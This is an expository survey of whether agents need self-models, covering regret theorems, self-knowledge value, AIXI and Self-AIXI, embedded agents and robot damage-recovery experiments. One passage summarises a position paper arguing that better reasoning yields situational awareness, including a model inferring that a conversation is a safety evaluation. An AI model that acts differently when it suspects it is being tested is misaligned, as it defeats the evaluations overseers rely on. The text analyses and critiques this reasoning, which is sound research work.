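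A planner often doesn't need to predict its own choices, because it assumes that it will take the best action at each later step. This assumption fails if something will stop it from doing so. Suppose a robot that drives carefully can cross a narrow bridge 95 per cent of the time if it keeps going, but a safety rule makes it turn back on 40 per cent of its attempts. Its real chance of crossing by the bridge is $0.6 \times 0.95 = 0.57$, while a ferry would get it across 80 per cent of the time. With a perfect transition model but no model of its own behaviour, the robot would choose the bridge because it expects a 95 per cent chance of crossing. If it could predict how often it would turn back, it would take the ferry.

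Selection theorems are poorly suited to showing that agents need this kind of self-prediction. They apply to agents with low regret, which can usually predict their later choices by assuming those choices will be good. The robot with the safety rule has a regret of at least 16 per cent compared with the best possible policy, even if it takes the ferry. Self-prediction is most useful to an agent with flaws it can't remove.

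### When tasks force an agent to track its own condition

The no-aliasing theorem gives better support for a self-model, because the histories an agent's memory has to distinguish can differ in a fact about the agent.

Suppose the robot is parked at its depot with 400 Wh left. On some days its five-kilometre morning trip used 250 Wh, and on others 350 Wh because a bearing had worn. Its current observation is the same in both cases. The next delivery is seven kilometres away, which takes about 350 Wh with a good bearing and 490 Wh with a worn one. Allowing for traffic and wind, say the robot arrives with probability 0.9 if the bearing is good and 0.1 if it is worn.

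These are the same chances as at the junction with the bridge sign, so each bet again has a margin of $\gamma = 0.4$. Suppose that in 20 per cent of randomly drawn cases, the robot's memory merges two such histories on a bet where the difference matters. Its average regret is then again at least about 0.09. A robot with lower regret must remember something about its own condition in at least some of these cases.

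A world model therefore has to include a given fact about the agent under three conditions. The fact has to affect outcomes, the agent has to be able to learn it from its history, and success at the agent's tasks has to depend on modeling it correctly.

If the bearing wears out overnight, the robot can't infer the bearing's condition from the morning's energy use. When both conditions are equally likely, the robot's chance of arriving is 0.5 given everything it has observed, and neither bet is better. Regret compares the robot with the best policy that has the same history, so not knowing the condition adds no regret. The ForkWorld agents were in the same position on their first visit to the fork. Whether their controls were swapped could count as a fact about the agent's body, but they had no evidence of it yet.

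The robot also doesn't need to remember whether the bearing is worn if its tasks never depend on it. Trips of up to five kilometres take at most 350 Wh, so a charge of 400 Wh is enough in either condition. Nor does it need to remember if it always charges to 800 Wh before it leaves, since that is enough to drive seven kilometres even with a worn bearing. Yamin and colleagues exclude such cases from their theorem by requiring that no action be good in both conditions. Nayebi describes this limit as "necessity is task-relative".

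When the conditions do hold, the required difference in memory can be large. Take the case in which an agent always reaches the critical state, the discount factor there is 0.9 and a wrong action loses 0.5. If the agent's overall loss is at most 0.09 in each condition, the theorem that Yamin and colleagues prove implies that the total variation distance between its two distributions of memory states is at least

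$$1 - 2 \times \frac{0.09}{0.9 \times 0.5} = 0.6.$$

An observer who saw only the agent's memory at that point could then tell, at least 80 per cent of the time, which of two equally likely conditions the agent was in.

Nayebi extends the no-aliasing result to "regimes", which are lasting conditions that reverse which bet is right. With $\gamma = 0.4$ and an average regret of 0.02, an agent can confuse two regimes in at most 4.5 per cent of cases on a bet where the confusion matters. Nayebi compares the resulting memory to the bodily drives that neuroscientists study, because it persists and affects behaviour on many tasks. But the result doesn't show that the memory is about the agent, since a regime can just as well be a week of bad weather.

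None of these results requires a compact model either. The robot could follow the rule "if the last trip used more than 60 Wh per kilometre, charge fully before a long trip". It needs to remember only one bit to follow that rule, and that bit doesn't help it decide whether to tow a trailer.

### What self-knowledge is worth

An agent that can ask for help has a clear use for a model of its own abilities. Suppose an agent succeeds with probability 0.9 on half of its tasks and 0.2 on the other half, and it can hand any task to a helper who succeeds with probability 0.6.

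If the agent can't tell the two kinds of task apart, attempting everything gives an average of 0.55 and handing everything over gives 0.6. If it can tell them apart, it attempts the tasks it is good at and hands over the rest, for an average of

$$0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.75.$$

Self-knowledge raises the agent's average from 0.6 to 0.75. Without it, the agent's regret is at least $1 - 0.6/0.75 = 20$ per cent, so any agent with lower regret must somehow distinguish the tasks it is good at from the ones it is bad at.

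The knowledge doesn't have to be perfect. If the agent judges each task correctly with probability $r$ and acts on its judgement, its average success is $0.4 + 0.35r$.

| How often the agent judges its ability correctly | Average success if it acts on its judgement |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.575 |
| 57% | 0.600 |
| 70% | 0.645 |
| 90% | 0.715 |
| 100% | 0.750 |

Below about 57 per cent, the agent would do better to ignore its judgement and hand everything over.

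The value also depends on the helper. In general, if $p$ is the agent's chance of success on a task and $u$ is the helper's, perfect self-knowledge is worth

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(p,u)] - \max(\mathbb{E}[p],u).$$

In this example, the agent's knowledge of its own abilities is worth most, 0.175, when the helper succeeds 55 per cent of the time. It is worth nothing if the helper is at least as good as the agent on every task, or no better on any. It is also worth nothing if the agent is equally good at everything, because the same decision about whether to use the helper is right for every task.

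A two-row table that lists the first type of task as "attempt" and the second as "hand over" earns the same 0.75, and a programmer could write it without giving the agent any estimate of its abilities. But the table can become wrong when those abilities change. If the agent's skills swap, so that it succeeds 20 per cent of the time on the first type and 90 per cent on the second, the old table averages $0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.4$, which is worse than the 0.6 from handing everything over. An agent that updated its estimates would eventually get back to 0.75.

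A fairly simple rule can correct part of the table. A failure is eight times as likely at a success rate of 0.2 as at 0.9, so two failures in a row multiply the odds that the agent has lost the skill by 64. If the chance of a loss was 5 per cent beforehand, it is now 77 per cent, and the agent should start handing those tasks over. But the rule can't detect the skill that the agent has gained, because the agent never attempts tasks of the second type. The agent would have to try one occasionally, which would lower expected success by 0.4 each time if nothing has changed.

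Separate tallies are also slow to update when many abilities depend on one part of the agent. If a camera gets blurry and 500 types of task depend on it, an agent that waits for two failures on each type before correcting that entry will fail about 1,000 times before the whole table is correct. An agent with a shared estimate of its camera's quality could correct all 500 entries after a few failures, because it stores that estimate only once, which also saves space.

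*Towards Gears-Level Understanding of Agency* (2022) describes a case between these two designs. A program plays a video game in which its character's jump height varies by level. At the start of each level it tests how high it can jump, then adjusts all its movement rules with a formula it has already learned. This is a self-model with one number in it. The program can rely on memorised adjustments while there are only a few such facts. But if a jump sometimes also fires a weapon, the program needs new rules about where to jump, and these are not a simple mixture of the old rules for jumping and shooting. Ten abilities that can each be present or absent have 1,024 combinations, and twenty have about a million. The post, which its author calls highly speculative, suggests that the program would then have to work out adjustments for itself, and that testing them in an internal model would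 be safer than testing them in the game. This is a plausible account of when a table of abilities stops being enough, but the post includes no experiment to support it.

### Separating one's own actions from other events

Michael Timothy Bennett has a different argument for necessity, which begins with cause and effect. In an example from Bennett, Welsh and Ciaunica (2024), in *Why Is Anything Conscious?*, Bob notices that Alice wears a raincoat when it rains and at no other time. From observation alone, Bob correctly concludes that the probability of rain given the raincoat is 1. If Bob wants rain and therefore forces Alice to put on the coat, the plan will fail, because the chance of rain stays what it was before. If it rains on 30 per cent of days,

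$$P(\text{rain} \mid \text{coat}) = 1, \qquad P(\text{rain} \mid do(\text{coat})) = 0.3,$$

where $do$ marks an event that someone has brought about from outside the usual chain of causes.

Bob needs to represent "Alice is wearing a coat because of me" separately from "Alice is wearing a coat". Bennett and colleagues call whatever distinguishes the two a causal identity. If it covers many of Bob's interventions, they call it a first-order self. They compare it to reafference, the sensory input caused by an animal's own movement. An insect that turns its head has to distinguish the resulting shift in its view from a movement in its surroundings. *Subjectivity, Bayesianism, and Causality* (2014) gives an earlier version of the idea, in which interventions tag some events as coming from oneself, much as the immune system distinguishes the body from foreign matter.

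For Bennett and colleagues, an organism needs a first-order self only under two conditions. It must be able to represent the difference between causing an episode and only observing it (the scale precondition), and its fitness must depend on doing so (the incentive precondition). Bennett (2026), in *No Selves, No Consciousness*, turns this into a theorem. If an organism can get better results by treating episodes it caused differently from those it only observed, its internal state must contain a tag that records whether it caused the episode.

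The theorem is sound if it refers to organisms that actually get those better results, but it is then close to a tautology, since nothing can act on a difference that its state doesn't record. It also requires very little, because a robot that logs its motor commands already has the tag without estimating its abilities or future behaviour. The incentive is absent if the agent causes every event that matters. In ForkWorld the agent caused all movement, and a record of past actions made little difference to the recurrent agents' success.

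Bennett adds two further levels. A second-order self is an agent's prediction of how someone else predicts it, and Bennett argues that an agent needs one to communicate reliably. In the proof, a speaker has to send one bit to a listener who is equally likely to take messages literally or reverse them. A speaker that can't find out which kind of listener it has succeeds half the time, but one that first sends a test message and sees how the listener decodes it can succeed every time.

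In a simulation with larger alphabets, speakers who assumed the wrong decoding got 18.5 per cent of messages across. Speakers who sent two well-chosen test messages got 92.6 per cent across, and those who already knew the decoding got 96.1 per cent across. This is good evidence that testing a channel helps. But the game in the proof can be solved with the rule "if the test comes back reversed, reverse the message", which contains nothing about how the listener sees the speaker. The rule counts as a second-order self only if that term covers any memory of how a listener responds.

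The third-order self concerns trust. Bennett considers a player that will later be tempted to exploit a partner. If the player can't remove that option in advance, the partner has no reason to trust it. In the basic simulation, free promises produced no trust. When the player could pay to bind itself, partners trusted it 44 per cent of the time in one-round games and 95 per cent in five-round games.

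The benefit here comes from the binding move, which a fixed rule can carry out. A shop can make its safe impossible to open before morning by following the instruction "set the time lock every evening". A model of its own future behaviour would help an agent discover that it needs such a lock, as it would have helped the robot whose safety rule turned it back at the bridge. But once someone has found the policy, an agent can follow it without the model.

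### Hostile surroundings

A broader argument that agents must model themselves applies to those that have to keep working while their surroundings change or other agents try to defeat them. Opponents look for patterns in an agent's behaviour, so the agent has to know its own patterns to hide them. Thinking also takes time and energy, which the agent has to weigh against the benefit of each decision. On this view, a robust agent must actively maintain a boundary between itself and everything else, as a living cell does.

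The point about opponents holds only in some games. Suppose a player and an opponent each show one side of a coin, and the opponent wins if the sides match. A player who shows heads 60 per cent of the time will win only 40 per cent of rounds against an opponent who notices and always shows heads. The player could study its own habits and correct them, but it could also toss the coin, which requires no self-knowledge and wins half the rounds on average against any opponent. Randomness is much less useful in a game like chess, where most random moves are bad, and a player who knew its own weaknesses could avoid positions that expose them.

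The comparison with a cell has a different problem, which is that a system can maintain itself without modeling itself. A bacterium uses feedback to keep its internal chemistry within limits, much as a heater with a thermostat keeps a room warm. Both respond to a present error without predicting their own future condition. Feedback is no longer enough when the agent has to act before the error appears, as the robot does when it decides whether to charge before a long trip. Whether the agent then needs a model of itself depends, as before, on whether its condition affects the outcome, shows up in its history and matters for its tasks.

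The boundary between self and world also doesn't have to be drawn around the individual agent. Philosophers have argued that a rational agent needs the concept "I" to know which actions it is performing intentionally, to connect general knowledge to action, to reflect on its reasoning, and to identify its basic reasons for acting. In *Rational Agency without Self-Knowledge* (2017), Roelofs argues that "we" could serve all four purposes for agents who are connected closely enough. Roelofs imagines a couple, Alfie and Bettie, who link themselves so intimately that each regards their two bodies roughly as other people regard their limbs, and neither has to know which of the two they are.

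A fleet of delivery robots could work in a similar way. A central planner that stores the condition of every robot and steers them all can keep the one with the faulty cell on short routes. That robot needs no record that it is unit 14. But the planner still needs a model of the fleet, and Alfie and Bettie still know about themselves as a pair. Roelofs therefore gives a reason to doubt that each capable part of a system must model itself, but not that the whole system must. Roelofs also points out that dogs act for reasons without any concept of themselves, so basic agency doesn't require a concept of "I".

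### Self-knowledge as a by-product of reasoning

An agent might acquire a self-model even if its tasks don't require one. *The Reasoning Trap* argues that this will happen to language models as they get better at reasoning. A valid rule of inference works for any subject, so a model that learns to infer that gold conducts electricity from "all metals conduct electricity" and "gold is a metal" can apply the same rule to premises about AI systems and itself. Better general reasoning, applied to what the model already knows about itself, should therefore give it more situational awareness.

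In the formal version, if a model has at least one premise about itself, such as that it is a language model, then better reasoning about external subjects never lowers its situational awareness. A large enough improvement raises it. The proof assumes that a better reasoner can reach every conclusion a weaker one can. This holds for valid deduction but not for guesses from incomplete evidence, where a better reasoner will reject some conclusions that a weaker one accepted.

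One of the paper's own examples illustrates the problem. The model reasons that safety evaluations involve increasingly sensitive questions, that this conversation has such questions, and that the conversation is therefore likely to be an evaluation. The conclusion doesn't follow, because ordinary conversations can also become more sensitive. Suppose 1 per cent of conversations are evaluations, all evaluations follow this pattern, and so do 5 per cent of ordinary conversations. The probability that this one is an evaluation is

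$$\frac{0.01}{0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.05} \approx 0.17.$$

A careful reasoner would conclude that it is probably not being tested. Its view of its situation would still be more accurate than that of a reasoner who jumped to the conclusion that it was, so the argument holds if situational awareness means accurate belief. But the added accuracy comes from both better reasoning and knowing how common evaluations are.

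The need for premises also limits which kinds of self-knowledge can arise this way. If a robot knows that unit 14 has a faulty cell and that it is unit 14, it can infer that it should avoid long routes. But it can't learn the second fact by reasoning about the fleet's database. It has to observe something, such as the number on its own chassis. Similarly, Waites's agent could describe the summary in its memory but had no evidence of where the summary came from. General reasoning is much better at establishing facts that hold for every system of the same type.

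*The Reasoning Trap* is a position paper and reports no measurements. If its argument is right, capable reasoners will tend to be able to work out facts about themselves with few extra resources. That would explain why capability and self-knowledge occur together, but it would not show that capability depends on self-knowledge. A model might also work out such facts only when a question calls for them, and do most tasks without them.

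## Idealised agents with and without a model of themselves

The usual candidate for the best possible agent with unlimited computing is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined in 2000 and which has no model of itself. A later variant, Self-AIXI, predicts its own choices. Other designs place the agent inside the world that it reasons about.

### AIXI and the world outside it

In this theory an environment is a program. It takes the history $h$ and the agent's action $a$, and gives probabilities for the next percept $e$, which consists of an observation and a reward $r$. AIXI considers every computable environment $\nu$ and starts with weights from Solomonoff's prior, which favours short programs. Its prediction is the weighted average

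$$\xi(e \mid h, a) = \sum_\nu w(\nu \mid h)\,\nu(e \mid h, a).$$

After each percept, Bayes' rule shifts weight towards the environments that predicted it well.

AIXI then chooses the action with the highest value

$$Q^*(h,a) = \sum_e \xi(e \mid h,a)\Big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(hae, a')\Big],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With only two actions and two percepts per step, a plan 20 steps long already has about a trillion branches. No computer can run AIXI exactly, even with unlimited time.

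AIXI uses the term $\max_{a'}$ in place of a self-model, assuming that it will take the best action at each later step. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI a "Cartesian dualist" and compare it to a person playing a video game. The player watches the screen and presses buttons, and nothing in the game can rewrite the player's policy. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes a related split in language-model agents, where software outside the model manages its memory, tools and permissions.

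This assumption leads to bad decisions if the environment can change the agent. The robot in the earlier example can cross a narrow bridge 95 per cent of the time if it keeps going, but a safety rule often turns it back, so it does better to take the ferry, which succeeds 80 per cent of the time. If the motors don't carry out the command to drive on, AIXI can learn this as a fact about the world. But if the rule replaces the command itself, the history records "turn back" as AIXI's own action. AIXI will still assume that it will drive on next time, so it will keep choosing the bridge however often it is turned back.

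Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, argue that AIXI can't predict changes to its own code or memory, even in principle. For example, it couldn't foresee that engineers will give it more efficient code. They warn that an agent that doesn't recognise that its hardware or memory might be altered may take large risks.

Copies of the agent cause a different problem. AIXI's predictions are guaranteed to converge on the truth only if it gives the true environment positive weight, a condition called a "grain of truth". But AIXI is harder to compute than any environment it considers. As Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) explain in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, it therefore doesn't consider worlds that contain a second AIXI. Two AIXI agents in the same world have no guarantee of ever learning to predict each other.

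### Self-AIXI

Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, keep AIXI's beliefs about the environment and add a separate set of beliefs about the agent's own policy. Self-AIXI starts with a class of policies $\pi$ and a weight $\omega$ for each. It predicts its next action as

$$\zeta(a \mid h) = \sum_\pi \omega(\pi \mid h)\,\pi(a \mid h),$$

and updates the weights by watching what it does, much as it would learn about anyone else. It then picks the action with the highest value

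$$Q^\zeta(h,a) = \sum_e \xi(e \mid h,a)\Big[r + \gamma \sum_{a'} \zeta(a' \mid hae)\,Q^\zeta(hae,a')\Big].$$

This formula differs from AIXI's only in taking an average over predicted actions instead of the maximum. A robot that chose this way would learn from its record how often it turns back, and would take the ferry.

Self-AIXI optimises only its next action, but the improvements accumulate. By the agent's own estimate, each choice is at least as good as the behaviour its self-model predicted. The self-model then learns from that choice to predict the better behaviour, and the next choice improves on that. Catt and colleagues compare this to MuZero, a game-playing program that trains a network to predict the moves its own search selects. Meulemans and colleagues describe how, if an agent plans $k$ steps ahead instead of one and its self-model learns to predict the resulting choices, planning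 another $k$ steps amounts to planning about $2k$ steps ahead.

### When the two agents do equally well

The main theorem about Self-AIXI is that, for every environment $\mu$ in the class it considers,

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu^{\pi_S}\big[V^*_\xi(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi_S}_\xi(h_{<t})\big] \to 0 \quad \text{as } t \to \infty.$$

Here $V^*_\xi$ is the highest value that any policy can achieve according to the beliefs $\xi$, which is AIXI's value. $V^{\pi_S}_\xi$ is the value of Self-AIXI's policy, and the expectation is over the histories that Self-AIXI produces in $\mu$. The theorem has three assumptions:

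- The true environment is in the agent's class of environments.
- Self-AIXI's own policy is in its class of policies.
- Self-AIXI is "sensible off-policy", a condition on how much it could lose through actions it doesn't take.

These values depend on the agent's beliefs. For Self-AIXI also to match AIXI's performance in the true environment, $\xi$ must learn to predict what would happen if AIXI's policy took over, using only the histories that Self-AIXI produces.

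The bridge example shows why the theorem needs a condition on untaken actions. Suppose the robot has no safety rule, but its self-model initially gives a 50 per cent chance that it will turn back. It values the bridge at $0.5 \times 0.95 = 0.475$ and takes the ferry. If it were on the bridge, it would keep going, since that is the better next step, but it never gets there to find this out. Its self-model correctly predicts every action it takes, yet the robot still loses 15 percentage points on every trip.

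To state the condition, let $\Delta$ be the agent's shortfall from the best possible value. The expected shortfall after the worst available action can be at most $1+\alpha$ times the expected shortfall after the action the agent takes, where $1+\alpha < 1/\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the ratio must stay below about 1.11. If the agent can then gain less than $\beta$ by improving a single action, its total shortfall is less than

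$$\frac{\beta}{1-\gamma(1+\alpha)},$$

or about $18\beta$ when $\alpha = 0.05$.

Catt and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that Self-AIXI meets this condition except with some exotic classes of environments. The choice of policy class matters too. The environment in the bridge example is ordinary, but the robot gets trapped because, under its class of policies, its behaviour elsewhere is no evidence of what it would do on the bridge. Catt and colleagues also left open which interesting classes of policies contain Self-AIXI's own policy.

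AIXI has no self-model and plans by searching through its possible futures, while Self-AIXI replaces most of that search with predictions of its own behaviour. Where the assumptions hold, the two reach the same expected reward. So with unlimited computing, high performance doesn't require a self-model, at least for an agent that nothing in its environment can alter or copy. Any advantage of self-prediction in this setting must come from limits on computing or data.

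Catt and colleagues tested this on five small tasks, using practical approximations of AIXI and Self-AIXI. Both learned a model of the environment with the same method and simulated 500 possible futures before each decision. In these simulations, the AIXI version chose its own later actions at random, while the Self-AIXI version used a prediction learned from its past actions. The table gives the average reward per step over the last 2,000 of 10,000 steps.

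| Task | Random later actions | Predicted later actions |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese Maze | −1.0 | 1.08 |
| Tiger | −0.29 | 0.5 |
| 4×4 Grid | 0.0 | 0.24 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Kuhn Poker | 1.98 | 1.93 |

The self-model helped considerably in the first three tasks and made no significant difference in the other two. The version without it can also perform optimally, but needs more computing and data. This is some evidence that self-prediction saves resources. However, there was only one run per task, and random actions are a very poor guess at what a competent agent will do. A fixed rule of thumb for later actions might have worked nearly as well as a self-model.

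### Agents inside the world

Self-AIXI has a model of its behaviour but still treats its policy and its environment as separate things. Orseau and Ring remove the separation in two steps. A space-embedded agent keeps its code and memory in the environment. At each step it proposes its next policy, and the environment determines what the next policy actually is. A space-time-embedded agent also has no computer of its own, because the environment carries out its computations. The value of such an agent is

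$$V(\pi_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi_t} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})\big[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\big].$$

Here $\pi_t$ is the content of the agent's part of the world at time $t$, and $\rho$ is the probability that the world produces this content from the earlier contents. The utility $u$ measures how good the result is, and $\gamma_t$ is the weight on time $t$. The formula has no separate terms for actions and observations. The designers choose only the initial program, which has a maximum length, and the best agent is the program with the highest value.

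One of Orseau and Ring's examples is set in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule. The agent starts as a square patch of cells, and its utility is 1 while a certain pattern inside it, its "heart", survives. Moving patterns called gliders can destroy the heart. The best patch is the one whose heart survives longest on average, and it may have to learn about its surroundings and react to them in sophisticated ways. But if a simple barrier stopped every glider, the best patch might contain no model of anything. Orseau and Ring accept that their best agent deals with self-reference only as far as is optimal for its environment, so being part of the world doesn't by itself force an agent to model itself.

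Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little. They study a smaller change to AIXI, which they call joint AIXI. It treats actions and percepts as a single sequence and predicts both with the same mixture of programs. In their test case, the environment repeats each action as the next percept. They prove that for some sequences of actions, the probability that joint AIXI's mixture gives to the correct percepts falls to zero as the sequence gets longer. The probability that AIXI's own mixture gives them never falls below a fixed positive number.

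No program in the mixture can generate joint AIXI's choices, so the proof has to allow for the worst possible actions. Nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever choose the harmful sequences, and rescaling its probabilities to add up to one lets it learn any deterministic environment. Still, the result shows that the old guarantees don't automatically carry over to an agent that also predicts its own actions.

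Meulemans and colleagues develop the idea further with embedded Bayesian agents, which hold beliefs about whole universes. Each universe specifies how the agent behaves as well as how everything else does, so the agent's own action is evidence about which universe it is in. Suppose there are two equally likely universes. In one, two robots each take the north road with probability 0.9, and in the other, each takes the south road with probability 0.9. Within each universe, the robots choose independently. A robot with separate beliefs about itself and its environment gives the other a 50 per cent chance of going north, whatever it does. If an embedded robot goes north, it becomes 90 per cent confident that it is in the first universe. The probability it assigns to the other robot having gone north too is then $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$.

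### A game against a possible copy

This kind of evidence can change which action is best. Meulemans and colleagues consider two agents that play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, choosing at the same time in each round. If both cooperate, they get 2 each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each agent tries to maximise only its payoff from the current round.

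At the start, each agent gives probability $\alpha$ to the hypothesis that the other is an exact copy of it. Otherwise, it thinks the other's policy is an independent draw from the same pool of deterministic policies. In fact they are copies, so they always make the same move. Let $m$ be the probability that a random policy from the pool would have made all the moves so far. If the players are copies, one draw has to fit the history, which has probability $m$. If they are independent, two draws have to fit, which has probability $m^2$. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the other player is a copy is now

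$$p = \frac{\alpha m}{\alpha m + (1-\alpha)m^2} = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + (1-\alpha)m}.$$

If the other player is a copy and the agent cooperates, both cooperate and the agent gets a payoff of 2 instead of 1. If the other player is independent, cooperating lowers the agent's payoff by 1 whatever the other does. If $p$ is the probability that the other player is a copy, the expected gain from cooperating is $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$, so the agent cooperates when $p$ is above one half.

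For example, let $\alpha = 0.2$. Suppose a tenth of the policies in the pool defect for as long as the other player does, and half of the rest stop defecting after each round.

| Rounds of mutual defection so far | $m$ | Probability of a copy | Expected gain from cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| 1 | 0.550 | 0.31 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.325 | 0.43 | −0.13 |
| 3 | 0.213 | 0.54 | +0.08 |

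Both agents defect for three rounds and cooperate from the fourth on. If $\alpha$ were about 0.09 or less, they would never cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues argue for a larger $\alpha$ on grounds of simplicity, because a universe with two identical agents takes roughly half as many bits to describe as one with two different agents.

The result also depends on a disputed rule for making decisions. Meulemans and colleagues use evidential decision theory, in which an agent picks the action with the best expected outcome, counting what the action is evidence for as well as what it causes. Causal decision theory counts only what the action causes. A causal agent could be certain that it faced a copy and still defect, because its choice doesn't influence the copy's, and defecting scores 1 more whichever move the copy makes. Two such agents would each get 1 per round instead of the 2 they would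 get by cooperating.

Even the evidential agent doesn't need to predict its own next move. When the fully optimal version plans, it ignores its self-model and uses only the probability of the other player's move given its own. Meulemans and colleagues point out that an ordinary agent would act identically if its model of the environment contained these probabilities. A shallow system with the rule "defect for three rounds, then cooperate as long as both players' moves have matched in every round" would also act identically in this game. Reasoning about similarity has the advantage that it also applies to games for which nobody has written a rule.

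### What an agent cannot predict about itself

A program can contain its own source code. One example is the instruction "print the following text, then print it again in quotation marks", followed by that same instruction in quotation marks. Carrying it out reproduces the whole text. By Kleene's recursion theorem, any program can be rewritten to obtain its own code in a similar way and then use it as data.

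A program can have its own code without knowing what it will do. It can't find out by running a complete step-by-step simulation of its own decision before it decides. If the decision takes $T$ steps, the simulation takes at least $T$, and reading the result takes at least one more, so $T$ would have to be at least $T + 1$. Some programs can predict their behaviour without a full simulation. For example, a robot whose rule is to turn back whenever its charge is under 30 per cent can do so by reading the rule.

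A diagonal argument proves that no shortcut works for every program. Suppose a predictor could take any program that chooses between left and right and always correctly report its choice in a finite time. Engineers could then build a robot that runs the predictor on its own code and goes the opposite way from the prediction. The prediction would be wrong, so no such predictor can exist.

The contradiction arises only because the robot consults the prediction and acts against it. An observer who keeps the prediction secret can correctly predict what the same robot will do. A robot that always does what it predicts also avoids the contradiction, but its predictions come true because it follows them, so their accuracy is not evidence of self-knowledge. This matters for tests that ask language models to predict their own behaviour.

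Predicting probabilities instead of definite actions partly avoids this problem. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about the output of programs that can consult the same oracle. If asked whether a program will go left with a probability above one half, it answers correctly unless the probability is exactly one half, in which case it may answer at random. Suppose the contrary robot asks this about itself, then goes right if the answer is yes and left if it is no. If its probability of going left were above one half, it would always go right, and if the probability were below one half, it would always go left. Both cases are contradictory, so the probability must be exactly one half, with the oracle answering yes half the time. The robot can then predict this probability correctly, but it can't guess its next turn any better than by tossing a coin.

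*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) proves that an agent with such an oracle can compute an optimal policy for every environment in a class that includes other agents of the same kind. The policy must be allowed to choose at random, because the oracle typically isn't enough to compute a deterministic one. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of oracle to construct a class of policies for Self-AIXI that includes Self-AIXI's own policy. An ordinary computer can approximate a suitable oracle with guesses that converge on the right answers, but nobody can tell how close they are at any given point.

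A real agent has to decide before such guesses settle. If the delivery robot takes a tenth of a second per decision, simulating its next 100 decisions exactly would take ten seconds, even if it knew what it would observe at each one. Its self-model must also fit in its memory. A memory of $n$ bits has $2^n$ possible states, and a self-model that occupies $k$ of those bits can distinguish at most $2^k$ of them. A program can reconstruct its fixed code from a short description, but it can't do this for everything its memory might come to hold. Unless the robot's decision rule has a shortcut, any self-model it uses in real time must therefore be coarse.

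A coarse self-model may still be all the robot needs. To choose between the bridge and the ferry, it only has to know whether its chance of continuing across the bridge is above $0.8/0.95$, or about 84 per cent. It can estimate that just by counting how often it has turned back.

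## Experiments on robots and small networks trained to model themselves

Researchers can test whether a self-model helps a real system by building the system with and without one and comparing the results. In almost all such experiments so far, they either supplied the self-model or used a training method designed to produce one. A better score then shows that a self-model helps that design, but not that other designs need one or that training for performance alone would produce one.

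### A robot that works out its own shape

In 2006, Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson described a four-legged robot with eight motors that started with no information about how its parts were connected. The robot made an arbitrary movement and recorded how its body tilted. A program then generated 15 candidate self-models, each a simulated body with a possible arrangement of the parts, and adjusted them to match the readings. Next it searched for the movement for which the candidates' predictions differed most, and the robot carried it out. After 16 movements, the program used the most accurate candidate to develop a gait in simulation.

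This method found the correct arrangement in 13 of 30 runs, compared with 7 or 8 of 30 when the robot chose its movements at random. The researchers used the best model to develop 30 gaits, which generally moved the real robot forward, while 30 random movement patterns did not. They then removed part of a leg. The robot estimated the length of the damaged leg with an average error of 2.2 cm, compared with 4.6 or 5.6 cm with random movements. It then developed a new gait that moved it forward again.

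The experiment shows that a robot can learn a self-model accurate enough to walk with. But random movement patterns are a weak baseline, and the experiment didn't include a robot that learned to walk without a self-model. The researchers argued for self-modelling on the grounds that learning by physical trial and error takes hundreds or thousands of tests. The program also had some help after the damage, because it kept the arrangement it had already found and adjusted only the sizes of the limbs.

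### Recovering without finding the damage

A robot may not need to know what has broken. Koos, Cully and Mouret (2013), in *Fast Damage Recovery in Robotics with the T-Resilience Algorithm*, gave a six-legged robot a simulation of its undamaged body and never corrected it. Instead, the robot learned where the simulation was wrong. For a gait $c$, it compared the distance $F_{\text{self}}(c)$ predicted by the simulation with the distance $F_{\text{real}}(c)$ that it actually covered:

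$$T(c) = |F_{\text{self}}(c) - F_{\text{real}}(c)|.$$

After a few tests, the robot could estimate this gap for untried gaits from when each leg would touch the ground. It then searched the simulation for fast gaits with a small gap. Gaits that rely on a missing leg have a large gap, so the robot avoided them without identifying the damage.

The method needed 25 three-second tests and about 20 minutes in total. Depending on the damage, the resulting gaits typically covered 30 to 65 cm in three seconds, while a standard gait covered at most 26 cm. Koos and colleagues also tried their own version of the 2006 algorithm and report that it found no working gait on the damaged robot. Some of its self-models had the wrong shape, and some gaits that worked in simulation failed on the real robot. This is limited evidence against the original method, because there were only five runs per condition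 and the new robot had 18 motors instead of eight.

An outdated self-model was much less useful when the robot lost a hind leg. The robot tipped over in about half of the tests, and the method did not significantly outperform a local search that adjusted gaits by testing them directly on the robot.

In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) had a six-legged robot recover from damage without using a body model during recovery. Before deployment, a program simulated millions of gaits and stored about 13,000 good ones in a map, with a predicted speed for each. The map arranged the gaits by the share of time each leg spent on the ground. After damage, the robot tried promising gaits one at a time, measuring the speed of each and updating its predictions for that gait and similar ones. It stopped when a gait it had tried was faster than 90 per cent of the highest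 speed it still predicted for any gait in the map.

| Condition of the robot | Standard gait (m/s) | Gait after adaptation, median (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
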